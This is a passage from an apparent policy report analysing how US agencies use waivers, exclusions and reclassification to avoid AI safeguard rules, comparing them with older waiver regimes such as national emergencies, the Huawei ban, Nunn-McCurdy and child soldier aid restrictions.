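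The changes at Energy and the EPA have a plausible innocent explanation. Energy's two systems were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which are general office assistants, and the EPA's was a records management tool. None of these seems likely to have been a principal basis for decisions about someone's rights or safety. Officials may have labelled them too cautiously at first and read the definition closely only when the label was about to create more work for them. Energy did not answer FedScoop's questions.

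The five departments that published nothing are harder to assess. Each may have met every requirement and failed to update its website, or it may have kept using systems that it was supposed to switch off. DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Agencies that were late in December 2024 asked OMB for more time and were given a date, whereas several said nothing publicly in April 2026.

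### The one visible waiver

Most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories, and the only one that FedScoop described was at the Department of Energy. Los Alamos National Laboratory has a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. In the field for independent review, the department wrote: "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB." (CAIO stands for Chief AI Officer.)

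The waiver is strange because the department also labelled the tool "not high-impact", and such a tool needs no independent review and so no waiver. If the label is wrong, the tool should have had all the other safeguards too, although the department did at least fill in those fields. Perhaps officials signed the waiver first and then decided that the tool fell outside the rule. Someone may also have picked the wrong option by mistake, because OMB made that field multiple choice.

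OMB also required agencies to publish a summary of each active waiver and its justification by 3 April 2026. The Energy Department's inventory page links to spreadsheets but shows no separate summary, so the public can more easily learn which safeguard the department waived than why. Even if the waiver is genuine, it hardly resembles the cases that waiver clauses exist for, because nobody's safety seems likely to depend on using a document search tool a month earlier.

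Other agencies had told the public little about their intentions. Langevin compared four compliance plans, most of them published in autumn 2025. The Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., expected to issue no waivers. DHS and GSA did not disclose whether they had any. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach.

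### Homeland Security's late update

DHS published its update in July, more than three months after the deadline. By then it had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact systems, but FedScoop found that it had also changed several labels.

CBP had listed its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity system as high-impact and filled in the safeguard fields. In July the entry read "presumed high-impact but determined not", with no reason given and the safeguard fields empty. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it perhaps the most troubling entry, saying "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." Deleting the fields is consistent with OMB's instructions, which require them only for high-impact systems. The missing reason is harder to excuse, because an agency that rebuts the presumption must publish a summary. By contrast,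 DHS explained its downgrade of a visa database that uses face recognition to detect fraud, describing the system as an advanced search function that is not a principal basis for any decision.

ICE moved its licence plate reader back to "pilot", although DHS had reported it as operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the reader's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Bowman conceded that these entries had contained little. The exemption covers only limited pilots, and DHS did not say how use of the reader had become more limited.

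Other changes were in line with the rule's aims. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified its Answer Engine screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked the appeal process "not applicable". ICE retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a person awaiting an immigration decision was to abscond. It also retired a tool for screening job applicants' CVs that it had started using only in January. DHS did not say whether the rule influenced either decision.

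Mobile Fortify, ICE's face-matching app, is the most important and least settled case. Its safeguards were unfinished in January, so by 3 April ICE had to complete them, obtain a waiver or stop using the app, unless the app qualified for an exemption. DHS gave no public update until July, and FedScoop's account of that update mentions neither the app nor a waiver. The app may be among the systems whose safeguards DHS then reported as complete. If so, it is unclear when ICE completed them and whether officers scanned faces without them in the meantime.

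### Measured against effective coverage

The inventories allow a rough attempt at the formula for effective coverage.

| Route | What the record shows | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Pentagon, intelligence and national security systems are missing from the inventory | Unknown |
| Reclassification | 110 uses presumed high-impact but determined not, against 445 labelled high-impact | About 20% |
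| Waiver | One, for a system labelled "not high-impact" | Under 1% |
| Use without compliance | Over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some information before the deadline | Unknown since |

The reclassification rate happens to match the hypothetical one used earlier to illustrate the formula. As an estimate of losses, it could be too high or too low. Some of the 110 determinations are surely correct and should not count as losses, but the rate leaves out tools that agencies moved straight to "not high-impact", such as Energy's, and tools that nobody flagged. GSA's inventory does not sort its uses by risk.

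DHS's 46 determinations removed 47% of its potentially high-impact tools from the rule, compared with roughly 14% for the other agencies together. Part of this gap is expected, because the rules presume that many law enforcement and biometric uses are high-impact, so DHS has more presumptions to rebut. But errors in these systems can lead to detention or deportation.

Non-compliance affects the final figure far more than waivers do. Coverage before exclusions would be about 12% if only 15% of the remaining systems had every safeguard, and about 80% if all of them did. Actual coverage has probably risen since the spring, mostly because of the VA, but an agency's statement that a safeguard is in place doesn't show that the safeguard is effective.

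The pattern so far fits the waiver model, but it fits the innocent explanation nearly as well. NASA, for example, first identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then assessed them and decided they did not meet the definition. Telling the two explanations apart would require reading the determinations and checking whether the systems' actual use changed, and nobody has published such a review.

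### Autonomous weapons

The record for weapons is even thinner. In 2019, about seven years after the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons took effect, a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, chiefly a high degree of autonomy and the potential to kill, or that the department had waived the review for any weapon that did.

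The first reading is more natural. Only a weapon that needs a review can get a waiver, so a spokesperson who knew of waivers would have had to choose words carefully to say that no review had been required. The directive also does not cover early research, and the most advanced programmes, such as the Air Force's drones that fly alongside fighters and the Navy's uncrewed ship Sea Hunter, were still experimental in 2023. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security suggested a less flattering explanation, that the original directive told officials to get a review without making clear whom to ask or how to start one.

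A review can affect what gets built even if nobody undergoes it. Engineers may have kept an operator in control of target selection partly to avoid the review, much as purchasing officers trimmed contracts to fit under a threshold. That would be a success for a rule meant to preserve human judgment, but it would be as hard to detect as evasion.

The 2023 revision clarified the procedure and widened some exemptions. The exemption for automated defences against missile salvos now covers networked defences whose human supervisor is elsewhere. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at George Mason University, observed that under the new exemption for weapons that protect drones, a supply robot crossing enemy territory could carry an automatic cannon for self-defence without senior approval. He thought almost any weapon on such a robot could count as defensive.

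The department has since become less forthcoming. When campaigners against autonomous weapons asked in January 2023 how it had used the review process, officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons. The defence committees may know of reviews or waivers that the public does not, because the department does not have to publish the notices and yearly reports that Basumallik and colleagues describe. The duty to give notice also covers only this directive, so it would not apply if the Barrier Removal Board waived some other testing rule for the same weapon.

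### Anthropic and the National Security Agency

The best-known waiver of 2026 concerns the vendor Anthropic, which signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its Claude was the first commercial large language model the government authorised for classified networks. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those bans conflicted with Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 2026.

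The appeals court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new term, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's Chief Information Officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

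The government argues that the armed forces cannot depend on software whose maker may restrict how they use it. The department feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from performing functions the department considered lawful, necessary and within the contract. Anthropic says that it sought assurances on two uses it considered dangerous, and that the government responded to a disagreement over contract terms with a label meant for security threats. It argued in court that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

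Each side has won once. Because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco held that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the department's views on AI. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that, under a 2018 law on supply chain security, the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Anthropic said that it disagreed and was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude but did not settle whether the company's two limits were sensible policy.

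Meanwhile, the NSA was reportedly still using Claude Mythos, although as part of the Defense Department it would ordinarily have had to stop. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* links this continued use to the NSPM-11 waiver for vendors, but the evidence is second-hand. The government has not published the waiver or its reasons, and nobody has said publicly who granted it.

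If the report is accurate, the waiver may undercut the designation, since an intelligence agency seems a poor place to accept a supplier that the department considers a significant risk. Or officials may have weighed the risk against a need that no other model could meet, as the Pentagon did when it accepted F-35s with Chinese magnets. Both explanations could be partly true, and a justification would help show which was more important.

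The limits that Anthropic wanted to keep were safeguards, but they existed only in a contract. The department removed them by insisting on "any lawful use", without needing a waiver. Effective coverage would not reflect this loss because it includes only what official rules require.

NSPM-11 may matter for the dispute beyond the NSA. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that if the administration lost in court, it could cite the memorandum and try again to cancel the contracts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, doubted that the White House wrote it for that purpose and saw it as preparation for the next dispute with a vendor.

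## What the record predicts for AI exemption clauses

AI waiver clauses date only from 2024, so nobody yet knows how officials will use them once they become routine. Older waiver clauses have been used for decades. Forecasters often use a method called reference class forecasting, in which they find how often something happened in similar older cases and adjust for the ways the new case differs. The reference class here consists of exceptions to competitive bidding, waivers of testing, sourcing and cybersecurity rules, and the waivers that accident investigators examined.

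The group is almost entirely American and mostly from defence. It is not a random sample, because GAO often reviewed the largest contracts and investigators went where people had died. The older rates usually count dollars or contracts, while the AI inventories count systems. Anyone making predictions now has seen the 2025 inventories, so only records published from 2027 onwards can test those predictions. All the dates below fall before January 2029, when a new president may replace the rules.

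| Prediction | Older rate behind it | What would refute it | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal waivers stay few | The national security exception covered 2% of defence spending without full competition | Agencies report waivers for more than 5% of high-impact systems in the 2026 or 2027 inventory | 30 June 2028 |
| Exclusion and reclassification remove more systems than waivers do | The single-source exception covered 74% of the same spending | Waivers outnumber "presumed high-impact but determined not" entries in either inventory | 30 June 2028 |
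| Justifications are formally complete but thin | All 27 military justifications met the rules, but 12 files had no market research | Three-quarters of published summaries give a fact specific to the system, such as an error rate | 30 June 2028 |
| One approval covers many systems | 22 of 27 contracts rested on six class justifications | An audit finds that nine in ten waivers cover a single system | 31 December 2028 |
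| Many waivers outlast their first term | 10 of 34 urgent contracts ran past the one-year limit | Fewer than one in ten waivers granted by June 2027 last more than a year | 31 December 2028 |
| A few offices account for most use, and nobody counts the most secret users | The Air Force had 73% of the spending under the national security exception | The top three agencies account for under half of waivers and reclassifications, or the Pentagon publishes a count for its national security systems | 30 June 2028 |

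### Few waivers and easier exits

Contracts using the national security exception made up less than 1% of all defence contract spending. Other routes usually suited officials better, and under the AI rules it is likewise easier to reclassify a system than to waive a safeguard.

NASA's shuttle programme is the main counterexample, with waivers for 77% of its critical items. Engineers couldn't plausibly classify a wing as non-critical, so they had to waive the rule. OMB's extensions for most flagged AI systems in December 2024 fit the same pattern, because agencies had missed a deadline and could get more time by asking. Waivers would therefore probably become more common if OMB started rejecting weak reclassifications, which would refute the first prediction but improve the record.

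The 5% threshold would be about 22 systems on a list the size of the 2025 one. Agencies' plans suggest there will be fewer waivers than that. The National Archives, for example, lets its Chief AI Officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) thinks the number could grow, and told FedScoop that waivers might show "how risk management implementation is really going".

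Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, made a more specific forecast in 2024, telling Federal News Network that law enforcement agencies would seek waivers by citing critical operations. He said they could also avoid the requirements by deciding that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Toh was right about the agencies and their motive, but DHS has so far disclosed no waiver and has instead used the second, easier method 46 times.

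If an auditor read the 110 determinations in the 2025 inventory and found nine in ten sound, the second prediction would fail in substance, even though reclassifications outnumber waivers by about a hundred to one. But the test leaves out exclusions, which probably remove more systems than either reclassifications or waivers.

Exclusions also tend to last, because nobody has to defend them case by case. The Pentagon left cyber weapons out of its autonomous weapons directive in 2012 and again in 2023. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, said other policies already governed them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Such gaps can also spread until a requirement covers few contracts. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) cites a GAO estimate that fewer than 1% of Defense Department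 and NASA contracts require certified cost data.

### Thin files and broad approvals

An approving official can quickly see whether a form is complete, but checking whether the entries are true takes knowledge of the system and some willingness to argue, so justifications can meet every requirement and still say little. The one visible AI waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos, names the safeguard and mentions the report to OMB but gives no reason. Agencies used much the same phrase, about the "principal basis" of a decision, to explain more than half of the downgrades that Brookings found.

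Toh raised the same worry about the safeguards that Congress wrote for intelligence agencies in the fiscal 2026 defence act. He wrote that they might become a "box-checking exercise" unless agencies turned words such as "efficacy" and "safety" into concrete specifications.

AI paperwork may not even be formally complete. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that the main federal AI policies required. Nearly half of agencies had not published an inventory, although they evidently used machine learning. CBP gave no reason when it reclassified its traveller identity system in July 2026. The files are therefore more likely to be thin than complete.

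Broad approvals save work because one document takes about as much work to write whether it covers one purchase or a hundred. GAO reported in 2012 that the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office each had a class justification for all its contracting. The civilian AI clause does not allow class waivers.

General-purpose software can lead to the same result. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that over three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported. When the Energy Department relabelled two Copilot products "not high-impact", it made one entry per product, regardless of how staff used it. One employee may draft meeting notes and another may rank job applicants under the same licence. Ranking applicants should get its own entry and safeguards, but that will happen only if somebody notices the use.

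The Pentagon faces fewer limits on broad approvals. Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. This suggests the Barrier Removal Board will look for rules to lift across many programmes rather than wait for individual requests. Outsiders will struggle to check whether it does, because the department does not have to publish the board's decisions.

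### Renewal and concentration

GAO's sample of urgent contracts supports predicting that a large minority of waivers will last too long, but not that most will. By the time a waiver comes up for renewal, staff have built their work around the system, and the waiver no longer has to be justified by the original emergency. For similar reasons, incumbents kept most of the follow-on contracts in GAO's national security sample.

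If waivers stay few, there will be little to measure. The Los Alamos waiver is the easiest to follow, because the Chief AI Officer must recertify it by April 2027. Exceptions that let an agency keep a disfavoured vendor may be more numerous. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allows them for operational imperatives, testing, threat intelligence and "other mission-critical applications". These grounds are broad enough to justify a second year as easily as the first. Agencies need not publish these exceptions, so the public may learn of a renewal only from an audit or a lawsuit.

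Secrecy only partly explains which offices rely on exceptions. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency used the national security exception for less than 10% of their contract money, while the NSA used it for all of its. Once an office has a class justification and staff who know how to use it, relying on it becomes routine. Under the AI rules, DHS accounts for 42% of the determinations that a presumed high-impact system was not high-impact, partly because of its police and border work. Langevin expects uneven use because some Chief AI Officers have expert staff while others also hold an unrelated job.

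The safest of the six predictions is that nobody will count the most secret users. According to Just Security, even NSM-25, which had more safeguards than its successor, did not appear to provide for external oversight, because its reports went to the president or the national security adviser.

### Whether older waivers are a fair comparison

A magnet in an F-35 stays the same after the Pentagon waives the rule against it, but AI models change. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release a primary criterion for future purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). If a vendor released a new model every three months and an agency adopted each one within 30 days, a waiver signed for the first would cover three successors before its first yearly certification. The agency could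 reasonably claim that an application is still the same one after its model is replaced.

This makes longer waivers and broader approvals more likely than the older record implies. It also weakens the prediction that waivers will stay few, since a 60-day test cannot fit into a 30-day schedule and officials will need some way around it. An update can also fix the fault that prompted the waiver, which is rarely possible with a magnet.

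AI vendors have refused terms, as Anthropic did over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, whereas suppliers in the older cases mostly wanted fewer conditions. A vendor with its own limits can preserve a safeguard after officials have dropped theirs, so the older cases may overstate the loss of safeguards. But the White House has since told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly resist its policies. That makes refusal more expensive, so the prediction from the older cases needs only a small correction, mostly for military systems.

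The vagueness of AI rules matters more. Officials can dispute whether a purchase was really urgent, but they all know what a one-year limit is. But Just Security observed in July 2026 that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and "principal basis" is similarly open to interpretation. Vague terms make reclassification easier and justifications harder to fault. They also make it easier to comply on paper, so an agency may not need a way around the rules. These effects all keep formal waivers rare without improving protection.

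Civilian agencies' AI waivers can be checked sooner than uses of the national security exception. The agencies must publish summaries of their waivers and keep public inventories, and reporters compared the entries within weeks of the April deadline. GAO's big audit of the national security exception came out more than a year after the last spending it covered. Officials have more reason to write a proper entry if they expect a reporter to read it, although the Los Alamos waiver and CBP's blank explanation suggest that this pressure is still weak.

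### What critics and defenders expect

The privacy group EPIC expects agencies to neglect rights because NSPM-11 gives them little guidance on protecting those rights. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the civil liberties of "American citizens", although the same protections cover noncitizens in the United States. The Brennan Center (2024) criticised the then-new civilian rules because no outside body reviewed either a waiver or a decision that the rules did not apply. According to its own summary, it had earlier asked OMB to drop the blanket exclusions for intelligence agencies and national security systems. CDT (2026) summed up the first year under Vought's memorandum as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice".

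The White House expects NSPM-11 to deliver both speed and safety. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), promises advanced systems that are robust and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. Nguyen and Horowitz make the case in more detail in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, sees the memorandum as a way for the government to trust AI that it cannot build itself. Agencies would test models in-house, put assurance into contracts and cut off a system that went wrong. He still wants Congress to write the main elements into law, because the memorandum does not settle who decides which uses are acceptable.

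Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the accountability it describes. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes a related gap in the memorandum, which forbids unauthorised surveillance but sets up no body or reporting duty to enforce the ban. The retired general Jack Shanahan, speaking of vendors rather than safeguards, suggested that NSPM-11 could support another attempt to cancel Anthropic's contracts.

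Critics and defenders disagree most about whether in-house testing will be real. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence director to submit standard testing methods by about 3 October 2026, for White House review before any publication. If agencies publish those methods with results from actual systems, Nguyen's account will look much stronger. If they publish nothing by the end of 2027, the public will have no more reason to trust the testing than it has now.

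### Compliance, survival and repeal

There may be few waivers simply because agencies are meeting the rules, as the VA's entries suggest. CBP's traveller identity system doesn't fit well with the opposing view, that officials reclassify systems to avoid work, because CBP had already filled in the safeguard fields before reclassifying it. The agency may have wanted to escape later monitoring, or it may have reread the definition in good faith.

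An auditor could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing systems that lost the high-impact label with those that kept it. If agencies reclassified systems mainly to avoid work, the systems that lost the label should have more unfinished safeguards. If agencies were mostly correcting mistakes, those systems should resemble the Energy Department's office assistants.

Another objection is that waivers save rules from repeal. The bidding rules, which have seven exceptions and have lasted since 1984, support this. But the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) had a section on waivers, and Trump rescinded the framework after about 19 months. One contributor to the R Street Institute's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* had already worried that the framework's categories might unduly limit national security uses.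 The cybersecurity scheme for contractors also had a waiver process when the Pentagon suspended its outside assessments. A waiver can satisfy people who object to a rule's effect in a few hard cases, but it does little for those who think the whole rule is too burdensome.

Even if all six predictions come true, repeal by a single memorandum could remove more protection than all the waivers combined, as happened to the national security framework. Vought replaced the civilian memorandum about ten weeks after the change of administration but kept most of the safeguards, which Anex-Ries reads as a sign that they have wide support. The directive on autonomous weapons is also only departmental policy, yet it has lasted since 2012, perhaps partly because it seldom constrained anyone. By 2019, no weapon had needed its senior review.

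Rules in statute are harder to remove because only Congress can repeal them. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the AI they use, and NSPM-11 could not rescind that duty. However, Toh calls these provisions "threadbare" next to the 2024 framework.

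## Time limits and higher approval

If waivers tend to outlast their first term and to be thinly documented, the obvious remedies are to set an end date or to require a more senior official's signature. Vought's civilian clause does neither, though it requires a yearly certification. The United States has used both remedies on other rules for decades, long enough to measure the results.

### National emergencies

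A president gains special powers by declaring a national emergency, and until the 1970s declarations had no end date. The history writer Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared during the bank crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A declaration now ends after a year by default, and Congress has a process for overturning it sooner, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The president can extend a declaration by publishing a renewal notice.

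Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Sorting them by what became of them gives these totals:

| Outcome by 24 June 2026 | Declarations |
|---|---|
| The president renewed it within the past year | 44 |
| A president revoked it | 32 |
| It lapsed because nobody renewed it | 5 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| Less than a year old | 3 |
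| No renewal or ending on record | 6 |

Half of the 44 renewed emergencies were more than 12 years old. The oldest, over Iran, dates from November 1979. On 24 March 2026 the president renewed four, covering South Sudan, cyberattacks, Russia and trade deficits.

The one-year limit on national emergencies has little force because the president who wants the powers can renew the emergency any number of times by giving notice, without showing that it meets any test. To end an emergency, Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. Congress has done this once, ending the COVID-19 emergency in 2023.

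An emergency that lasts a long time is not necessarily an abuse. Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions that the government still wants, and presidents have revoked 32 of them. The Iraq emergency of 2003 is harder to defend, because presidents were still renewing it in May 2026 even though the president ended the original order's substantive provisions in 2014. Later orders that built on the emergency may still depend on it, however.

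The default did remove some powers that nobody wanted any more. The swine flu emergency of 2009 apparently lapsed this way, as did two from 2020, on the electricity grid and critical minerals, after a new president took office. But the limit applies to each declaration separately, so it doesn't stop a president from declaring a second emergency. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, a year after the president had declared a new one with the same practical effect.

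### The ban on Huawei equipment

A time limit worked better in section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019. One part of the section bars agencies from contracting with companies that use equipment from Huawei or certain other Chinese firms as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the government's work. *Expired* (2022), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the example of a contractor with Huawei equipment in an office in Thailand.

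Congress created two ways to waive the ban. Agency heads could grant one-time waivers until 13 August 2022. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, can grant waivers in the interests of national security, and that power has no end date.

| Waiver | Scope | End date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, August 2020 | Low-risk, high-volume items | 30 September 2020 | The Director extended it |
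| Pentagon, extension | The same, including food, clothing and transport | 30 September 2022 | Expired |
| USAID, the foreign aid agency | Internet and phone services for overseas work where no other technology is available | 30 September 2028 | Not yet due, though the government has since closed the agency |

The Pentagon told Inside Defense in 2020 that it was not seeking waivers for other kinds of purchases. When its extension ran out two years later, the law firm Mayer Brown warned contractors that the ban now applied to them in full unless the Pentagon obtained another waiver. Agency heads could no longer grant waivers themselves, because Congress had set an expiration date on that power. *Section 889 Part B to Take Full Effect for DoD Contractors*, an alert from another law firm, PilieroMazza, argued that even existing agency waivers were probably ineffective.

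The limit probably held for practical reasons as much as legal ones. Contractors had to replace some cameras and routers, a job they could finish. The Pentagon also had to persuade an official outside the department, who gained nothing from its contracts for food and clothing. But nobody knows how many contractors had really replaced the equipment when the exemption expired, because they report on their own equipment after a "reasonable inquiry".

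An AI waiver that postpones a test is similar, because the agency can finish the test. A waiver of the appeal process for a secret system leaves the agency no task to finish, and officials are likely to renew it for as long as they use the system.

### Why renewals come easily

In the waiver model, the official who bears a fifth of a harm of 10 and faces a burden of 8 waives whenever the benefit exceeds 10. The waivers that come up for renewal then have benefits spread evenly from 10 to 20. If a year of use shows the harm to be 15, only the half with benefits above 15 are still worth having.

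| Who decides on renewal | Waivers renewed | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same official, with a burden of 8 | 90% | 0.45 |
| The same official, with a burden of 1 because the paperwork is familiar | 100% | 0 |
| Someone who bears all of the harm and has no paperwork | 50% | 1.25 |

The first official renews the waiver when its benefit is above 11, which is a fifth of 15, plus 8. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why an end date changes little if the same person signs again. An end date works better if someone else decides on the renewal, or if the official has to produce something new, such as the result of the missing test.

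### Weapons programmes that run over budget

Weapons programmes that go far over budget face a harsher default. Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* explains the law, which Congress passed in 1982 and has since tightened. A major programme has a "critical breach" when its cost per unit rises at least 25% above its current estimate or 50% above its original one. The Secretary of Defense must then end the programme unless he certifies to Congress that:

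- it is essential to national security;
- the department's cost assessment director finds the new estimates reasonable;
- it has a higher priority than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control further cost growth.

From 1997 to 2017, 42 of 202 major programmes had at least one critical breach, according to the Department of Defense's *Updates to Selected Analyses from the Performance of the Defense Acquisition System*. The department ended four of the 42 instead of certifying them: a Navy missile defence system, an Army reconnaissance helicopter, a new helicopter for the president and a set of vehicle radios. Several others breached only because the department had already decided to end them, which reduced the orders and spread the fixed costs over fewer units.

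So programmes were terminated in about one case in ten. POGO's *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from a watchdog group, calls the law a "box-checking exercise" and proposes that Congress should have to approve any programme that continues after a critical breach. It compares four terminations with 37 breaches since 2007. That comparison is a little unfair, because one of the four terminations dates from 2001 and 13 of the 37 breaches were lesser ones that require only a report. But the main criticism stands, because by the time costs have risen by half, the department has usually spent years on the programme and has no substitute. The Secretary is also certifying something the department chose to buy.

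Even after certifying a programme, the department must explain the root cause of the cost growth and restructure the programme, which normally loses its last approval and has to earn it again. For example, the Secretary certified the Sentinel, the Air Force's next land-based nuclear missile, in 2024 after its cost had grown by 81%. More than two years later, on 5 December, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that the missile was still only close to regaining approval for full development.

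Managers also found ways to avoid a breach. The Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned order of AH-1Z attack helicopters from 105 to 58, and its programme manager said the purpose was to avoid a critical breach. Until 2006 the department could also reset the estimate it measured cost growth against. Congress then required it to measure growth against the original estimate as well, and 11 programmes immediately had to report significant breaches, the less serious kind. But the same act let 25 programmes revise their original estimates without declaring a critical breach.

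### Military aid and child soldiers

The Child Soldiers Prevention Act of 2008 requires an even more senior official, the president, to approve waivers. Each year the State Department lists countries whose forces, or armed groups they support, recruit or use children. In the following fiscal year, the United States may not give those governments certain kinds of military aid or license certain arms sales to them. The president can waive the ban if he finds that a waiver is in the national interest and certifies that the foreign government is taking "effective and continuing steps" to deal with the problem.

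Presidents have waived the law for more than $7 billion in arms sales and aid over 14 years, about 97% of what it would have stopped, according to the Stimson Center's *Data and Trends*. Fifteen of the 24 countries that have appeared on the list were there for five years or more.

Even refusing a waiver often withholds little aid. For fiscal 2024 President Biden granted waivers to eight of 17 listed countries, but the Congressional Research Service's *Child Soldiers Prevention Act* (2023) notes that the countries without waivers are often those for which little or no relevant aid is planned. By April 2023 the previous year's waivers had released more than $57 million for four countries, and the government had planned no aid for the other eight on that year's list. Counting waivers by country would therefore make the law look far stricter than counting dollars. In October 2022 a record number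 of countries received no waiver, yet more than $230 million was still due to governments on the list, according to Human Rights Watch figures in Air Force Times' *US cuts military funding to 7 countries for use of child soldiers* (2022).

Administrations have defended the waivers as necessary for counterterrorism and for training more professional armies. The argument has some merit, because an army that loses its American trainers may also lose a reason to behave better. But a government that expects a waiver every year has little reason to change. The Progressive (2022) reports that Somalia received one ten years in a row. It contrasts such countries with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the UN documented only a handful of cases of recruitment by government forces over a decade. One country is weak evidence, though, and Congo has also received waivers.

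Officials can also leave a country off the list, which works like reclassification. In 2019, some State Department offices reportedly argued for listing Saudi Arabia, but it was not listed, even though that year's report cited its support for Sudanese fighters who included boys aged 14 to 17.

### What a senior signature adds

Neither the Nunn-McCurdy Act nor the child soldier law clearly shows that requiring higher approval leads officials to request fewer waivers. Nunn-McCurdy breaches fell from about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). But budgets were tighter, fewer programmes started and cost estimates improved over the same period, and the service's earlier report noted that few analysts credit the act itself. Child soldier waivers require the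 president's signature, yet both the list and the use of waivers grew.

The files improved somewhat, as Congress now receives a root-cause analysis for every programme that survives a critical breach. But the quality varies. Some of the department's cost reports give technical detail, while others state only that the programme breached because its costs grew.

Senior approval also seems to narrow some waivers. Seven of the eight that Biden granted for fiscal 2024 were partial, and the one for Russia covered only sales connected with the International Space Station. Nothing in the American AI clauses is that precise. But narrowing the waivers withheld only 3% of the money over the life of the law, so most of what the president excluded must have been aid that nobody planned to give.

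Waiver decisions also often pass to less senior officials. Stimson Center's *CSPA Implementation Tracker* records a 2021 waiver for Mali that the Secretary of State signed under authority delegated by the president. In August 2025 the president delegated the waiver decisions to the Secretary again, according to PolicyRisk's *POTUS Hands Child Soldier Waivers to State Department Boss* (2025). The 2025 list came out almost eight months late, in February 2026, and the waiver decisions due by the end of September 2025 had still not appeared when the Stimson Center reported on the list.

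In the waiver model, requiring higher approval makes a request more burdensome but does not necessarily change how much of the harm the signer feels. A defence secretary wants the missile at least as much as its programme manager does. The intelligence director who ruled on the Pentagon's Huawei waivers did not need the contracts, which probably mattered more than the director's rank. A senior official also has less time to read each file.

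### Urgent cases

Requiring higher approval does the most harm when time is short. Under the law in 2016, up to 255 days could pass between a manager's first suspicion of a critical breach and the Secretary's certification. A missile programme that lasts decades can absorb such a delay, but troops who need a defence against a new drone cannot wait that long.

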